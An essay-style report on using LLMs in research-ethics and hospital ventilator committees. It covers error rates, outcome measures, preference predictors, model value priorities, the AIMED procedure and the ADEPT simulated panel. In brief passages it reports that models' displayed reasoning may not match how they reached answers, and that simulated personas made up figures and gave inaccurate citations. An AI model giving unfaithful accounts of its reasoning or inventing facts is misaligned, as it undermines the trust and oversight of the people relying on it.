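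| Model | Average time (minutes) | Answers rated "very good" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 77.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.6 | 56.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.3 | 45.2% |

Claude also invented the least information and found the most departures from the guidance. It did the same job much better than the other models, which matters to a committee about to buy one. But even Claude's answers fell short of the top rating more than a fifth of the time, on a task that consists largely of comparing a leaflet with a written standard.

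Six applications are too few to show that a model is safe. Suppose a model had reviewed all six without a serious mistake. If it makes a serious mistake on a proportion $p$ of applications, the chance of six clean reviews is $(1-p)^6$. This is still 5 per cent when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/6}\approx 0.39.$$

By the usual statistical standard, a model that makes no errors on six applications could still have a failure rate of more than a third. After fifty reviews without an error, the rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

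These models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but it is hard to say how many fewer from the published tests. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, for example, evaluated Gemini and DeepSeek in November and December 2025, but on authorship disputes rather than applications to do research. A committee can test a new model on fifty of its own old applications, including some in which its members found faults.

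### What better models would leave unsolved

Some reasons for caution don't depend on how many mistakes a model makes. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) summarises the risks that Hosseini and colleagues, two of whom work for Advarra, see in using AI to oversee research. An AI tool could leak the sensitive information in applications about people, animals and biological hazards. Accountability can also weaken if committee members treat its output as authoritative.

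Seah adds in Kusterbeck's article that doctors have the medical training to question a diagnostic tool, while many IRB members have no formal training in ethics and may be unable to question moral advice. He is partly right. A community representative can tell without such training that an information sheet would frighten her neighbours, but she may not notice that the software has misread a guideline or left out a well-known objection to placebo trials. Someone who knows the guidelines and the common objections should therefore check the software's report.

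Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope that newer "reasoning" models will make this checking easier, because they display the steps that lead to an answer. Grohmann replies that, according to research by Anthropic and others, the displayed steps don't always match what the model did. Committee members can still evaluate the steps as an argument, but they can't rely on them as proof of how the system reached its conclusion.

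AI can also worsen the old problem of researchers and ethics committees relying on each other to prevent errors. Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, told Kusterbeck that researchers expect the committee to catch ethical errors, while the committee expects the researchers to have got the science right. His committee has already received protocols that its members believe an AI system wrote. If the committee checks such a protocol with a similar system, the two systems may miss the same fault, and both the researchers and the committee may feel reassured.

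### What a survival estimate measures

Hospital committees have less paperwork to check and more need for facts about patients. The ventilator committee's AI system estimates survival by comparing each patient with similar past patients. Somebody must first choose what it should estimate, such as a patient's chance of leaving hospital alive or how many years of life a ventilator would add.

Suppose the three patients who need the two free ventilators are elderly, middle-aged and young. Their chances of survival on a ventilator are 80, 60 and 30 per cent respectively, as before, and none of them will survive without one. Each patient's expected gain in years is therefore their chance of survival multiplied by the years they would live if they survived.

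| Patient | Chance of leaving hospital alive | Further years if they survive | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Middle-aged | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Young | 30% | 50 | 15 |

If the committee ranks patients by their chance of leaving hospital, the elderly and middle-aged patients get the ventilators. If it uses the same table to rank them by expected years of life gained, the elderly patient drops from first place to last and the young patient gets a ventilator instead. This change lowers the expected number of survivors from 1.4 to 0.9 but raises the expected years of life gained from 16 to 27.

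Even a technical detail can decide who gets treatment. Suppose the developers count only the years up to a limit of $T$, because they have no reliable data beyond it. For any limit between 5 and 50 years, the elderly patient gains 4 years and the young one gains $0.3T$, so the young patient ranks higher only if

$$T>\frac{4}{0.3}\approx 13.3.$$

Raising the limit from ten years to fifteen gives the ventilator to the young patient instead of the elderly one. A developer might choose ten years simply because the hospital's electronic records go back that far.

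Adjusting for quality of life would involve another moral choice. One doctor in Benzinger and colleagues' German survey warned that AI could discriminate against people with disabilities. The doctor wrote that many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life. A system that used healthy people's guesses would give disabled patients a lower score than one that used disabled people's own reports.

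Any single formula might fail to match what people care about. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about donor kidneys, and 10 of them used thresholds or treated a patient's characteristics in some other non-linear way. For example, a person might think that living fifteen years instead of five matters far more than living fifty instead of forty. Multiplying chances by years can't reflect that difference, because it gives every year the same weight.

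The committee should therefore choose the outcome measure itself, before it sees how real patients rank. It can also ask for the results under both measures and discuss the patients whose ranks differ between them, as they do here for the elderly and young patients. If the software's developers chose the measure, they would unintentionally make part of the committee's final judgment.

### When past decisions shape the figures

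Medical records describe what happened to patients, which depends partly on what doctors decided. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this dependence in disputes about whether further treatment is futile, meaning unlikely to work or not worth pursuing. If doctors believe that patients with a certain condition will die, they may withdraw treatment. The patients then die, and the records seem to confirm the belief.

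Suppose a fraction $s$ of these patients would survive with full treatment, but doctors withdraw it from a fraction $w$ of them, regardless of their chances, and all of those die. The survival rate in the records is then

$$s(1-w).$$

If 20 per cent of patients would survive with treatment but doctors withdraw it from half, the recorded survival rate will be 10 per cent. An AI system that learns from these records will estimate a 10 per cent chance of survival for the next patient. If this lower estimate leads doctors to withdraw treatment from three-quarters of patients, the recorded rate will fall to 5 per cent, although the treatment works as well as before.

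The ventilator committee can ask how many of the deaths in the data followed a decision to stop treatment. Counting only patients who received full treatment would help, but it could overestimate survival because doctors may have continued treating the patients who seemed strongest.

Even with accurate estimates, the committee would still have to decide how small a chance is too small. Prince and colleagues call thresholds such as 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent arbitrary, and point out that a patient who otherwise faces certain death may reasonably want to take a very small chance. They also observe that doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when they are really refusing it because of its cost. A committee that asks an AI system whether treatment is "futile" may get an answer that mixes up three questions, so it should ask them separately: whether the treatment will work, whether the patient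 would value the result, and whether someone else needs the bed more.

Prince and colleagues think AI could also help families and doctors understand their disagreements. Software would use the patient's history, prognosis and goals to produce a table of what the two sides agree and disagree about. For example, a family might believe a patient will speak again while the doctors are sure he won't. More information may resolve that factual disagreement. Or both sides might expect him never to speak again but disagree about whether he would want to live that way.

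This is a good use of AI, with one reservation: the tool would also identify "irrational or unrealistic expectations". Judging that a hope for full recovery is unrealistic takes medical evidence, but judging that a dying man is irrational to want another month in intensive care takes a view about what makes life worth living. The family and the doctors should both be able to correct the table before a committee relies on it.

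### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient is unconscious or confused and has left no clear instructions, somebody has to work out what he would have wanted. Doctors usually ask relatives, but Prince and colleagues cite research in which relatives and other representatives got patients' preferences wrong in a third to a half of cases. A patient preference predictor is a proposed AI system that would help work out these preferences. The original version would use the patient's characteristics and data on what similar people prefer. A later, personalised version would also learn from material by or about the patient.

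Benzinger and colleagues reviewed 44 publications, only one of which reported empirical research. Supporters argued that better predictions would give more patients the treatment they want and relieve relatives of some of the burden. They also argued that software could reach small hospitals and surgeries that have no ethics service. Critics feared that statistics about similar people would replace the patient's own values, and that relatives would lose confidence if the software disagreed with them. Some also warned that hospitals could adjust a system so that its predictions suit their budgets. The publications contained almost no discussion of how people and software would work together.

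Accuracy may also be limited because patients change their minds. According to Prince and colleagues, some research on patients with advance instructions suggests that only 70 per cent of preferences about end-of-life care stay stable over time. A system that perfectly reproduced what patients had once said could therefore be wrong about nearly a third of what they want now. This error rate is close to the lower estimate for relatives, although the figures come from different studies and are only roughly comparable.

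The doctors in Benzinger and colleagues' survey read a description of an imagined predictor and wrote down what they hoped and feared. The most common hope was for faster decisions (122 of the 400 responses), followed by greater objectivity (88). The most common fear was that decisions would become less human (146), and 46 doctors mentioned wrong predictions. Those who found ethically difficult situations stressful were slightly more favourable (correlation 0.10). Nobody had used the program, so the survey shows what doctors expected but can't show how they would behave.

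One doctor objected that "Irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate". A man who promised his late wife that he would die at home might refuse a ventilator that nearly everyone like him would accept. A predictor that relied on similar people would probably predict that he would accept it. A personalised one might predict his refusal if he had written the promise down, and his daughter might know about the promise anyway.

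For the ventilator committee, the two kinds of wrong prediction have very different consequences. If the system wrongly predicts that a patient wants a ventilator, he may receive treatment he would have refused, and another patient may go without. If it wrongly predicts that he doesn't want one, he loses his chance to live. When ventilators are scarce, the staff will also be tempted to believe the prediction that frees a machine. The committee could require that no one be removed from the queue because of a prediction alone, and that the doctor look for supporting evidence from people who know the patient.

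### Asking the AI which values matter most

An LLM will also answer a direct question about which rule is best. To find out which values such answers reflect, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the choice was between holding a psychiatric patient against his will and discharging him. Twenty-five physicians answered each dilemma once, and 12 LLMs answered each one ten times.

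The researchers measured disagreement with the binary entropy. If a proportion $p$ of answers favour one option, it is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when they split evenly. The median for the physicians was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models, the median was 0. The models were also no less consistent on dilemmas that divided the physicians sharply.

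A committee that asks the same model for its opinion ten times may therefore get the same answer ten times, from which the members learn almost nothing about whether reasonable people would agree. The ventilator committee's five members could get a firm recommendation on a question that would divide a group of doctors.

Consistency has some value, since it seems unfair for a patient's treatment to depend on which doctor is on duty. But a committee can achieve consistency by adopting a rule, which its members can explain and change. Chandak and colleagues warn that if hospitals use one model's advice without checking it, that model's values will affect patients on a large scale.

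They also estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each value, and found the weights that best explained the choices. Most models fell within the range of the physicians' priorities, and the models differed considerably from each other. The exact weights should be read with some caution, because when other physicians relabelled the options, they agreed with each other only 59 per cent of the time. Still, no model represents the medical profession as a whole, and a hospital that changes its supplier may also change the values behind the advice it gets.

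The way a committee describes itself may also affect the AI's advice. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, tested 11 LLMs on 208 invented cases about rare diseases. All the models favoured justice over the other three values, usually in the sense of sharing resources equally rather than giving more to those in greatest need. They favoured justice most when a committee had to decide, and gave more weight to the patient's good or wishes when a medical team or an individual did.

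Zhao and colleagues identified the decision-maker from the text of each case, and cases that go to committees may differ in other ways. For example, they may involve scarce money more often, which would itself be a reason to think about justice. Chandak and colleagues found more variety using other dilemmas, so the result doesn't mean that every model always puts justice first. The ventilator committee can easily test for the effect by requesting the same brief twice, once saying that a committee will decide and once that a doctor will, and seeing whether the arguments change.

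It should also ask which meaning of fairness the software uses. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four meanings of justice: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing equally, and doing the most good overall. A lottery for ventilators shares chances equally, while a rule that favours the best chances of survival aims at the most good. Calling one of them "the fair option" in a brief takes the choice between these meanings away from the committee. Benzinger and colleagues report that the developers of METHAD, an ethics adviser that returns a number for or against treatment, left justice out of its algorithm. METHAD would therefore be of little use to a committee that has to choose between patients.

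Training the system on the members' past answers would not be a reliable alternative, because people change their minds. Four of the 20 participants did so during Keswani and colleagues' interviews about allocating kidneys. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a good deal of human oversight.

### Matching each task with a check

Before the ventilator committee asks the AI for a brief, the chair can name someone to check each planned task. She might ask the doctor to check the survival data and the community representative to check how the brief describes disabled patients. The members should keep any task that nobody is able or willing to check.

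| Task for the AI | What can go wrong | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing or inconsistent documents | It overlooks a gap | Staff read a random sample of the applications it passed |
| Proposing the level of review | A dangerous study escapes full discussion | A person reads the application before anyone lowers the level |
| Summarising an application or the literature | It leaves out an important fact or invents a source | One member reads the original and opens the sources |
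| Comparing a draft decision with earlier ones | It treats unlike cases as alike or repeats an old bias | Members decide whether the cases are alike and whether the earlier decision was right |
| Estimating survival | The outcome measure favours some patients, or the data reflect earlier withdrawals of treatment | The committee chooses the measure, and a doctor compares the estimates with the hospital's own records |
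| Predicting a patient's wishes | Statistics about other people replace what this patient wants | The doctor asks people who know the patient, and never relies on the prediction alone |
| Setting out a dispute between a family and doctors | It presents a difference in values as a factual error | Both sides correct the account before the committee reads it |
| Recommending a rule | One model's values influence every case | Members judge the rule themselves and give their own reasons |

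## Separating AI preparation from human decision: the AIMED procedure

A committee that has chosen the AI's tasks still has to decide when the AI does them. If the five members use an LLM while they discuss the ventilator rule, it will be hard to tell afterwards which reasons were theirs. Rivelli's "AI-assisted Iterative Method for Ethical Deliberation" (AIMED), introduced in a preprint, avoids this problem by having the AI finish its work before the deciding committee meets. AIMED is one of the most detailed written procedures for dividing moral work between software and people.

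### Finding options and justifying them

Rivelli borrows a distinction that the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the "context of discovery", in which scientists come up with an idea, and the "context of justification", in which they defend it. A chemist might get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream. The dream explains why she thought of it, but she needs experiments to show that she is right.

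Rivelli holds that an LLM can suggest a rule, but that its suggestion doesn't count in the rule's favour. This follows from his "Ethical No-Free-Lunch" principle, which requires people to supply the values. For example, the model's recommendation is no reason to hold a lottery, but the claim that a lottery gives the sickest patient an equal chance can be one, once a member is prepared to defend it.

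According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Reichenbach's version was more complex, and philosophers still dispute how to draw the distinction. Most don't read it as a sequence in time, since a scientist can develop a theory and assess it in the same week. Rivelli turns it into a sequence and gives the two jobs to different people. This separation is stricter than the philosophy requires, but it lets an outsider check whether a committee followed it.

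Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, used the distinction to defend AI in science, arguing that a neural network nobody understands can still lead scientists to well-justified results because its output is only one part of a longer process. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) replies that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because researchers have to judge beforehand whether a tool is reliable enough to guide their work. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, won funding partly because its developers had good theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions. A hospital makes a similar judgment when it lets an LLM draft the options, since its committee will spend its meetings on those options.

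The hospital also cannot rely on experiments as the chemist can. It can test a survival estimate, but no test can show whether equal chances matter more than extra lives, so the committee has to justify that part of its decision by its own argument alone.

### The five criteria

Rivelli sets five conditions for using AI legitimately in moral decisions:

- Identifiable people supply the values and endorse the final argument.
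- AI helps only to find and draft options, and its output adds no weight to any of them.
- Each proposal reaches the committee as a procedure with fixed steps that people can inspect, which he calls a Deterministic Governance Proposal.
- People alone debate whether to accept, amend or reject it, and the record attributes every reason and dissent to the person who gave it.
- Whoever adopts the proposal must monitor the results, and revise or withdraw it if they differ from the expectations that justified it.

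The demand for fixed steps comes from Rivelli's earlier work on keeping AI systems out of direct control of critical processes. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, whereas a fixed procedure always gives the same result for the same inputs. The procedure can still use probabilities, such as survival estimates, as long as it specifies the thresholds, when to refer a case to a person, and what to log. A lottery would presumably qualify too, because it follows fixed steps to draw names at random.

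### The ventilator rule in four stages

The hospital starts in the summer, well before the influenza season. In stage one, a librarian collects 400 triage policies and articles. A topic-modelling program finds sets of words that tend to occur together, such as "lottery", "random" and "equal", and an LLM suggests a label for each set. Another program maps citations between authors, and might show that intensive-care doctors and disability scholars hardly ever cite each other. Rivelli relies mainly on established programs like these and uses the LLM only to help interpret the results. The librarian then writes a short brief on the ambiguities, conflicts of value and practical gaps in the literature. For example, the librarian might note that some policies use "benefit" to mean leaving hospital alive, while others use it to mean years of life gained.

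In stage two, a small group of experts from outside the committee works with an LLM. The hospital appoints a statistician, an ethicist and an intensive-care doctor from another hospital. They state a guiding value, for example that the hospital should use its ventilators to save lives while treating patients fairly. The LLM turns this value into several precise rules and points out where each conflicts with other principles. The experts challenge its drafts and correct its mistakes.

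Suppose they end up with three proposals, all of which exclude patients with an estimated chance of survival below 10 per cent. The figures below are for the familiar case of two ventilators and three patients with chances of 80, 60 and 30 per cent.

| Proposal | Rule | Expected survivors | Sickest patient's chance of a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The patients with the highest estimates get the ventilators | 1.40 | 0 |
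| Lottery | The hospital draws lots for every ventilator | 1.13 | 2/3 |
| Mixed | Half the ventilators go to the highest estimates, and the hospital draws lots for the rest | 1.25 | 1/2 |

The mixed rule gives one ventilator to the patient with the 80 per cent chance and draws lots between the other two patients, so the expected number of survivors is

$$0.8+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6+0.3)=1.25.$$

In stage three, the five committee members meet without the LLM. They check whether the proposals are faithful to the guiding value, compare them, and choose one, with or without amendments. If no proposal is acceptable, they send them all back with an explanation. Rivelli requires a record of the whole discussion and a written argument for the choice that does not rely on the AI. Suppose four members choose the mixed rule and the lawyer votes against it because she thinks the second ventilator should also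 go where it is most likely to save a life. Her objection goes into the record under her name.

Stage four starts when the hospital tries out the rule, perhaps on last winter's patient records, and continues for as long as the rule is in force. A manager collects outcome data and complaints from families and staff. If something is wrong, it usually goes back to the drafting group. The hospital repeats the literature analysis only if its understanding of the problem has changed.

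Rivelli wants responsible people to be identifiable but doesn't specify who signs what. The hospital could arrange it like this:

| Stage | Document | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mapping the literature | Problem brief | The librarian |
| 2. Drafting | Guiding value and competing proposals | The three experts |
| 3. Deciding | The rule, the reasons for it and any dissent | All five committee members |
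| 4. Monitoring | Reports on results and requests for revision | A named manager |

The signatures matter because the 10 per cent minimum came from the drafting group. If a patient later dies because of this minimum, the experts should have to explain why they proposed it, and the committee members why they kept it.

### How much the drafting group decides

The drafting group has a great deal of power under this procedure because it chooses the guiding value. Rivelli compares the committee to programmers reviewing code and writes that its role is "not to engage in an open-ended debate". A committee that took this literally would only check whether the proposals carried out someone else's moral view. But he also requires the committee to explain in its written argument why the chosen value should take priority, and it can't do that honestly unless it is free to reject the value.

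The simplest remedy is for the committee to choose the guiding value itself before drafting starts, and to keep the right to change it after seeing the proposals. This requires an extra meeting. It still meets Rivelli's requirement that different people draft and decide, because the committee members wouldn't work with the LLM.

The list of options can also favour one side, even if everybody agrees on the value. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing* discusses how this happens in science. Anthropologists once almost all accepted that our ancestors used carved stones mainly for hunting. That view met a serious challenge only after many women entered the field in the 1970s and a rival theory appeared, that the stones were mainly for preparing edible plants. The philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik argued in 1994 that careful testing can't remove this kind of bias, because scientists can only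 find the best of the theories they have. If all of those share a bias, the winner will share it too.

Dellsén replies that her argument fails if scientists can judge a theory on its own and reject even the best one available. An AIMED committee can do this, since it can send everything back. But he also argues that a new theory can rationally lower our confidence in the old ones, because we learn from it something about what the possibilities are. On a committee, the chaplain might likewise consider the ranking rule good enough until he sees the mixed rule and realises how little the hospital would have to give up to give the sickest patient a chance. If nobody had drafted the mixed rule, he could still have rejected the ranking rule, but he would have had no reason to.

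Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* that extra options change what people choose. They added a compromise and a "reframed" alternative to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. The reframed alternative changes the terms of the conflict, for example by involving someone the original options ignored. Five people judged each dilemma, and their collective choice was one of the added options in about 61 per cent of cases. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result without recommending anything.

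The same study gives a reason to let LLMs help write it. When judges compared alternatives in pairs, compromises written by people won 29 per cent of the time, while those from three LLMs won 57 or 58 per cent. But the human writers were graduate students or people with graduate degrees, not experts on the problems, and the proposals were about 25 words long. However, GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 68 per cent of comparisons overall but only 44 per cent on feasibility, where the human ones won 43 per cent. Someone who knows how the ward runs at night should therefore check that the drafts are practical before the committee reads them.

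Having an LLM shorten the list would be unwise. The LLMs that Choi and colleagues tested chose an added option 82 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had written it and 41 per cent when a person had. Human judges chose the added option at almost equal rates, 62 and 60 per cent. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an LLM that selects machine-written proposals more often might drop the nurse's idea before anyone on the committee saw it.

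### The objection of "authority laundering"

Rivelli considers automation bias the most serious practical objection to AIMED. The committee might formally approve the LLM's draft without judging it. The AI's suggestion would then look like a human decision, which he calls "authority laundering". He gives three replies.

The committee receives several competing proposals, so its members have to ask which is best and why instead of simply saying yes or no to one answer from the machine. This helps only if the proposals really differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different models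 also gave similar answers, so using a second model may not add much variety.

These scores probably overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers to a request expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. In the 2026 paper's own test, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river, but the rest included many rarer comparisons. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

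Neither study involved moral rules, but the finding about prompts suggests an easy precaution. The drafting group can ask the LLM for one rule that saves the most lives, one that gives people equal chances and one that favours those in greatest need, rather than for "three options". Its members can also write their own proposal before they see any of the LLM's.

Even proposals that differ a lot can share a fault. Suppose the system estimates that a woman with lung disease has an 8 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator, when the true figure is 40 per cent. All three proposals exclude her because they require at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. The members could debate ranking and lotteries without noticing the error, since comparing the proposals draws their attention to the differences.

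Rivelli next replies that a stepwise procedure encourages criticism, because finding a flaw in an algorithm is easier than arguing with a wise-sounding pronouncement. This is plausible for flaws in the steps. The nurse can ask what happens to a patient who arrives unconscious with no medical records, and see at once that the rule doesn't cover this case. Flaws in the data are harder to find this way. The rule "Exclude patients below 10 per cent" is clear, but readers can't tell from it that the estimates are wrong for one disease. They may even assume that a precise number is a technical matter the experts have settled.

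His last reply is that the committee must write its own reasons. To justify the mixed rule, it has to argue that the rule is fair and that fairness should matter this much here, rather than cite the model's rating of the rule as the fairest. This is the best of the three defences, because a member who tries to write such an argument will often discover that she doesn't have one. The requirement is also easy to evade. If the LLM's notes on each proposal contain a persuasive paragraph, a tired member can reword it and sign. The hospital could make this harder by giving members the rules and their expected results first, and the LLM's notes only after each member has written a few sentences.

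Nobody yet knows how well these defences work together, since Rivelli reports no trial of AIMED. He suspects that it is faster and more creative than ordinary deliberation, but he presents it mainly as an account of what makes AI assistance legitimate. A procedure can formally meet all five criteria even if its committee approves everything it receives. A hospital that adopts AIMED should therefore count how often the committee amends or rejects proposals, because two years without either would mean that the drafting group is remarkably good or that the committee has stopped judging them.

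### Fixed rules and unusual patients

Rivelli's demand for fixed steps conflicts with his own argument that applying a general norm requires judgment from people who are part of the situation. If the algorithm decides every case, nobody uses that judgment at the bedside.

He could answer that the algorithm can specify when to call a person. The ventilator rule might let the bedside doctor refer a case to a senior colleague if she has evidence that the estimate is misleading for this patient. The committee must then decide how wide to make the exception. If it is too narrow, the doctor will have to follow the rule even in cases where she can see it failing. If she can refer any patient she is worried about, the exceptions may go to the families who argue loudest, and the hospital would lose the main advantage of having a rule.

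Fixed steps suit some moral questions better than others. Patients competing for a ventilator have a strong claim to be treated by the same rule, and the committee can write that rule before it knows who they are. Fixed steps are less suited to deciding whether to keep treating a dying man whose daughters disagree about what he wanted. A clinical ethics committee could use a literature brief and a list of options in his case, but an algorithm for families like his would miss most of what matters.

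AIMED gets much of its flexibility from revision. Rivelli writes that ethical governance can't be a fixed set of rules and must keep learning, and stage four is his way of achieving this. But a revision helps only later patients, and it depends on the hospital noticing a problem.

With ventilators, the hospital might not notice, because the death of every patient whom the rule excludes will seem to confirm the estimate. Only patients with lung disease who do get ventilators can expose the mistake, so the manager has to look for them in quieter months or at other hospitals. Suppose she finds eight, of whom three survived. If their chance of survival really were 8 per cent, the probability of three or more survivors would be

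$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{8}{k}(0.08)^k(0.92)^{8-k}\approx 0.02.$$

That is enough to suspend the minimum for these patients and call the drafting group back. The committee should ask for this comparison when it adopts the rule, because routine monitoring of deaths would never produce it.

### Emergencies

Rivelli recommends AI because he thinks institutions deliberate too slowly for the crises they face, but AIMED also takes time. If each of the first three stages took a week, the hospital would have a rule after three weeks. If the committee rejected one draft, the drafting and deciding stages would have to be repeated, and the rule would take five weeks. The hospital must also find three experts who are not on the committee, which a small hospital may not be able to do.

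The committee should therefore run the full procedure in the months before the influenza season. If a shortage arrives first, it could adopt a provisional rule from another hospital, set to expire after perhaps two weeks, and start at stage two, since other hospitals' experience has already shown what the problem involves. It should be more reluctant to drop the separation between drafters and deciders, because people who have spent the night refining a proposal with an LLM under pressure are the least likely to see what is wrong with it.

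### The charge of technocracy

AIMED gives the drafting to experts and the decision to a committee, so critics may call it technocratic. In reply, Rivelli suggests citizens' panels, which would join stage three and evaluate the proposals, with expert guidance if needed. He concedes that his criteria don't solve the problem of democratic participation. They only limit what the AI may do within whatever form of participation an institution chooses.

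However, stage three is late to involve the public. By then the experts have chosen the guiding value and the LLM has drafted the rules, so a panel of patients would be choosing from a list that others wrote. People with lung disease might have questioned the 10 per cent minimum if the hospital had asked them in the summer. The hospital could invite patients' groups to comment on the problem brief and propose guiding values, then ask some of the same people to examine the draft rules. They would need those rules in ordinary language, with examples of who would and wouldn't get a ventilator, because a patient may learn very little from a flow chart that a statistician can check in ten minutes.

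## Using AI to widen and summarise the discussion

AIMED keeps the AI out of the meeting where people decide, but other researchers have built AI systems for the discussion itself. One kind simulates a debate between people with different moral views, which may reveal objections that a committee has missed. Another drafts a statement that all members of a divided group can accept.

### A simulated panel on ventilators

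*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced ADEPT, a system in which an LLM plays every member of an ethics panel. Each member is a persona with a moral outlook defined in a text file, which sets out its main principle, the questions it asks, how it weighs options and which arguments it avoids. The software gives the model the case and a fixed list of options, then collects each persona's opening statement, rebuttal and secret vote with reasons. It logs every prompt and reply, so anyone can look up how an argument entered the debate.

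Zohny tested ADEPT on a case much like the invented hospital's. An English health authority expects 58 patients to need ventilators within three days and has 32. The panel had to recommend one of four rules:

- Reassessment: the patients with the best chances get the ventilators, but doctors reassess them every 48 hours and may move a machine from a patient who gets worse to someone else.
- Tie-break lottery: the best chances come first, and if patients tie for the last ventilator, a lottery settles it, with an extra ticket for health workers and people from the poorest areas.
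- No withdrawal: the best chances come first, and patients keep their ventilators unless treatment becomes futile.
- Worker bonus: the same as reassessment, but with extra points for essential workers.

He ran the debate with two panels of six. Four personas sat on both, and he replaced the other two.

| Persona | Vote in the first panel | Vote in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
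| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist (judges by results) | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | Tie-break lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not on the panel |
| Deontologist (judges by duties) | Not on the panel | No withdrawal |
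| Legal adviser | Not on the panel | Tie-break lottery |

Both panels chose the tie-break lottery 4–2, but for different reasons. In the first panel, supporters talked about discrimination, trust between families and staff, and the wrong of taking a ventilator from one patient to save another. In the second, the legal adviser argued that no English legal authority supports taking a ventilator away just to give it to someone else. The consequentialist then counted lawsuits, lost public trust and staff resignations against reassessment. Both the consequentialist and the nurse changed sides.

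### What two debates can show

Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome. But he ran each panel only once, on a model set to vary its answers from run to run, so some votes might have changed even with the same members.

Three of the four continuing personas voted differently the second time (the preprint's abstract says that all four changed their final positions). Suppose that in a rerun with the same members, each of the four had a probability $q$ of changing its vote, independently of the others. The chance of three or more changes would be

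$$4q^3(1-q)+q^4.$$

This is about 8 per cent if $q$ is 0.3 and about 31 per cent if $q$ is 0.5. The value of $q$ is unknown because Zohny did not repeat either debate. A committee could estimate it by running each panel twenty times. Replacing one persona at a time would also help, because the legal adviser and the deontologist were introduced together and either could have caused the changes.

The recorded reasons don't settle the matter. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the work, Zohny says the nurse switched once the legal adviser explained the legal risks. But the justifications he quotes from the nurse's vote are about the bond with the patient and the harm of removing a ventilator too early.

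The consequentialist's figures also changed. In the first debate, it claimed that reassessment would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. In the second, it claimed that the tie-break lottery would save under 2 per cent fewer people than reassessment, which is about one person at most, even if all 58 patients survived. The facts of the case were the same in both debates, so the model seems to have made up at least one of these figures.

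Zohny acknowledges these problems. The care ethicist persona gave inaccurate citations, and other personas listed references that need checking. The personas also apply their theories more neatly than people do, and a text debate has none of the hierarchy that can silence a junior nurse. Both panels may have chosen the lottery only because the underlying model tends to produce rules that sound fair and uncontroversial. He therefore describes ADEPT as a laboratory for exploring disagreements and doesn't claim that it finds right answers.

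The debates were useful regardless of the votes because they exposed a gap in one of the rules. The text of the tie-break lottery doesn't mention withdrawing ventilators, and two personas read it in opposite ways. The legal adviser took it to allow withdrawal only when treatment was futile, while the virtue ethicist rejected it because only the no-withdrawal rule guaranteed that patients would keep their ventilators. A human committee that saw this would know that the rule needed a sentence about withdrawal.

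The invented hospital's rule, part ranking and part lottery, has the same gap, because it doesn't say what happens if a patient with a better chance arrives the next day. One debate would be enough to reveal this, and the members could confirm it by rereading the rule.

### Why a simulated vote is weak evidence

One model produced all six votes, so the personas can share its mistakes. A chair who tells the committee that "the panel backed the lottery 4–2" would wrongly suggest that six advisers had studied the question. Whoever chose the personas could also keep changing them until the preferred rule won.

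Copies of a model can even lose information when they debate each other. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave groups of AI agents different facts about 710 everyday moral disputes and 1,044 issues in the news. Each agent started with a yes or no position, and the groups debated for three rounds. By the end, the agents had dropped between 22 and 72 per cent of the relevant facts from their answers, depending on the model and the set-up. Discussion itself caused much of the loss. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 per cent of the relevant facts when they all read each other's answers, but only 19 per cent when they worked alone for three rounds.

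The agents also drifted towards agreement. In most set-ups, the final majority matched the answer the model gave without any debate in 65 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to stop facts being lost. Mixing models from three developers helped more. These groups kept 60 per cent of the important facts, compared with 36 per cent for groups of three versions of GPT.

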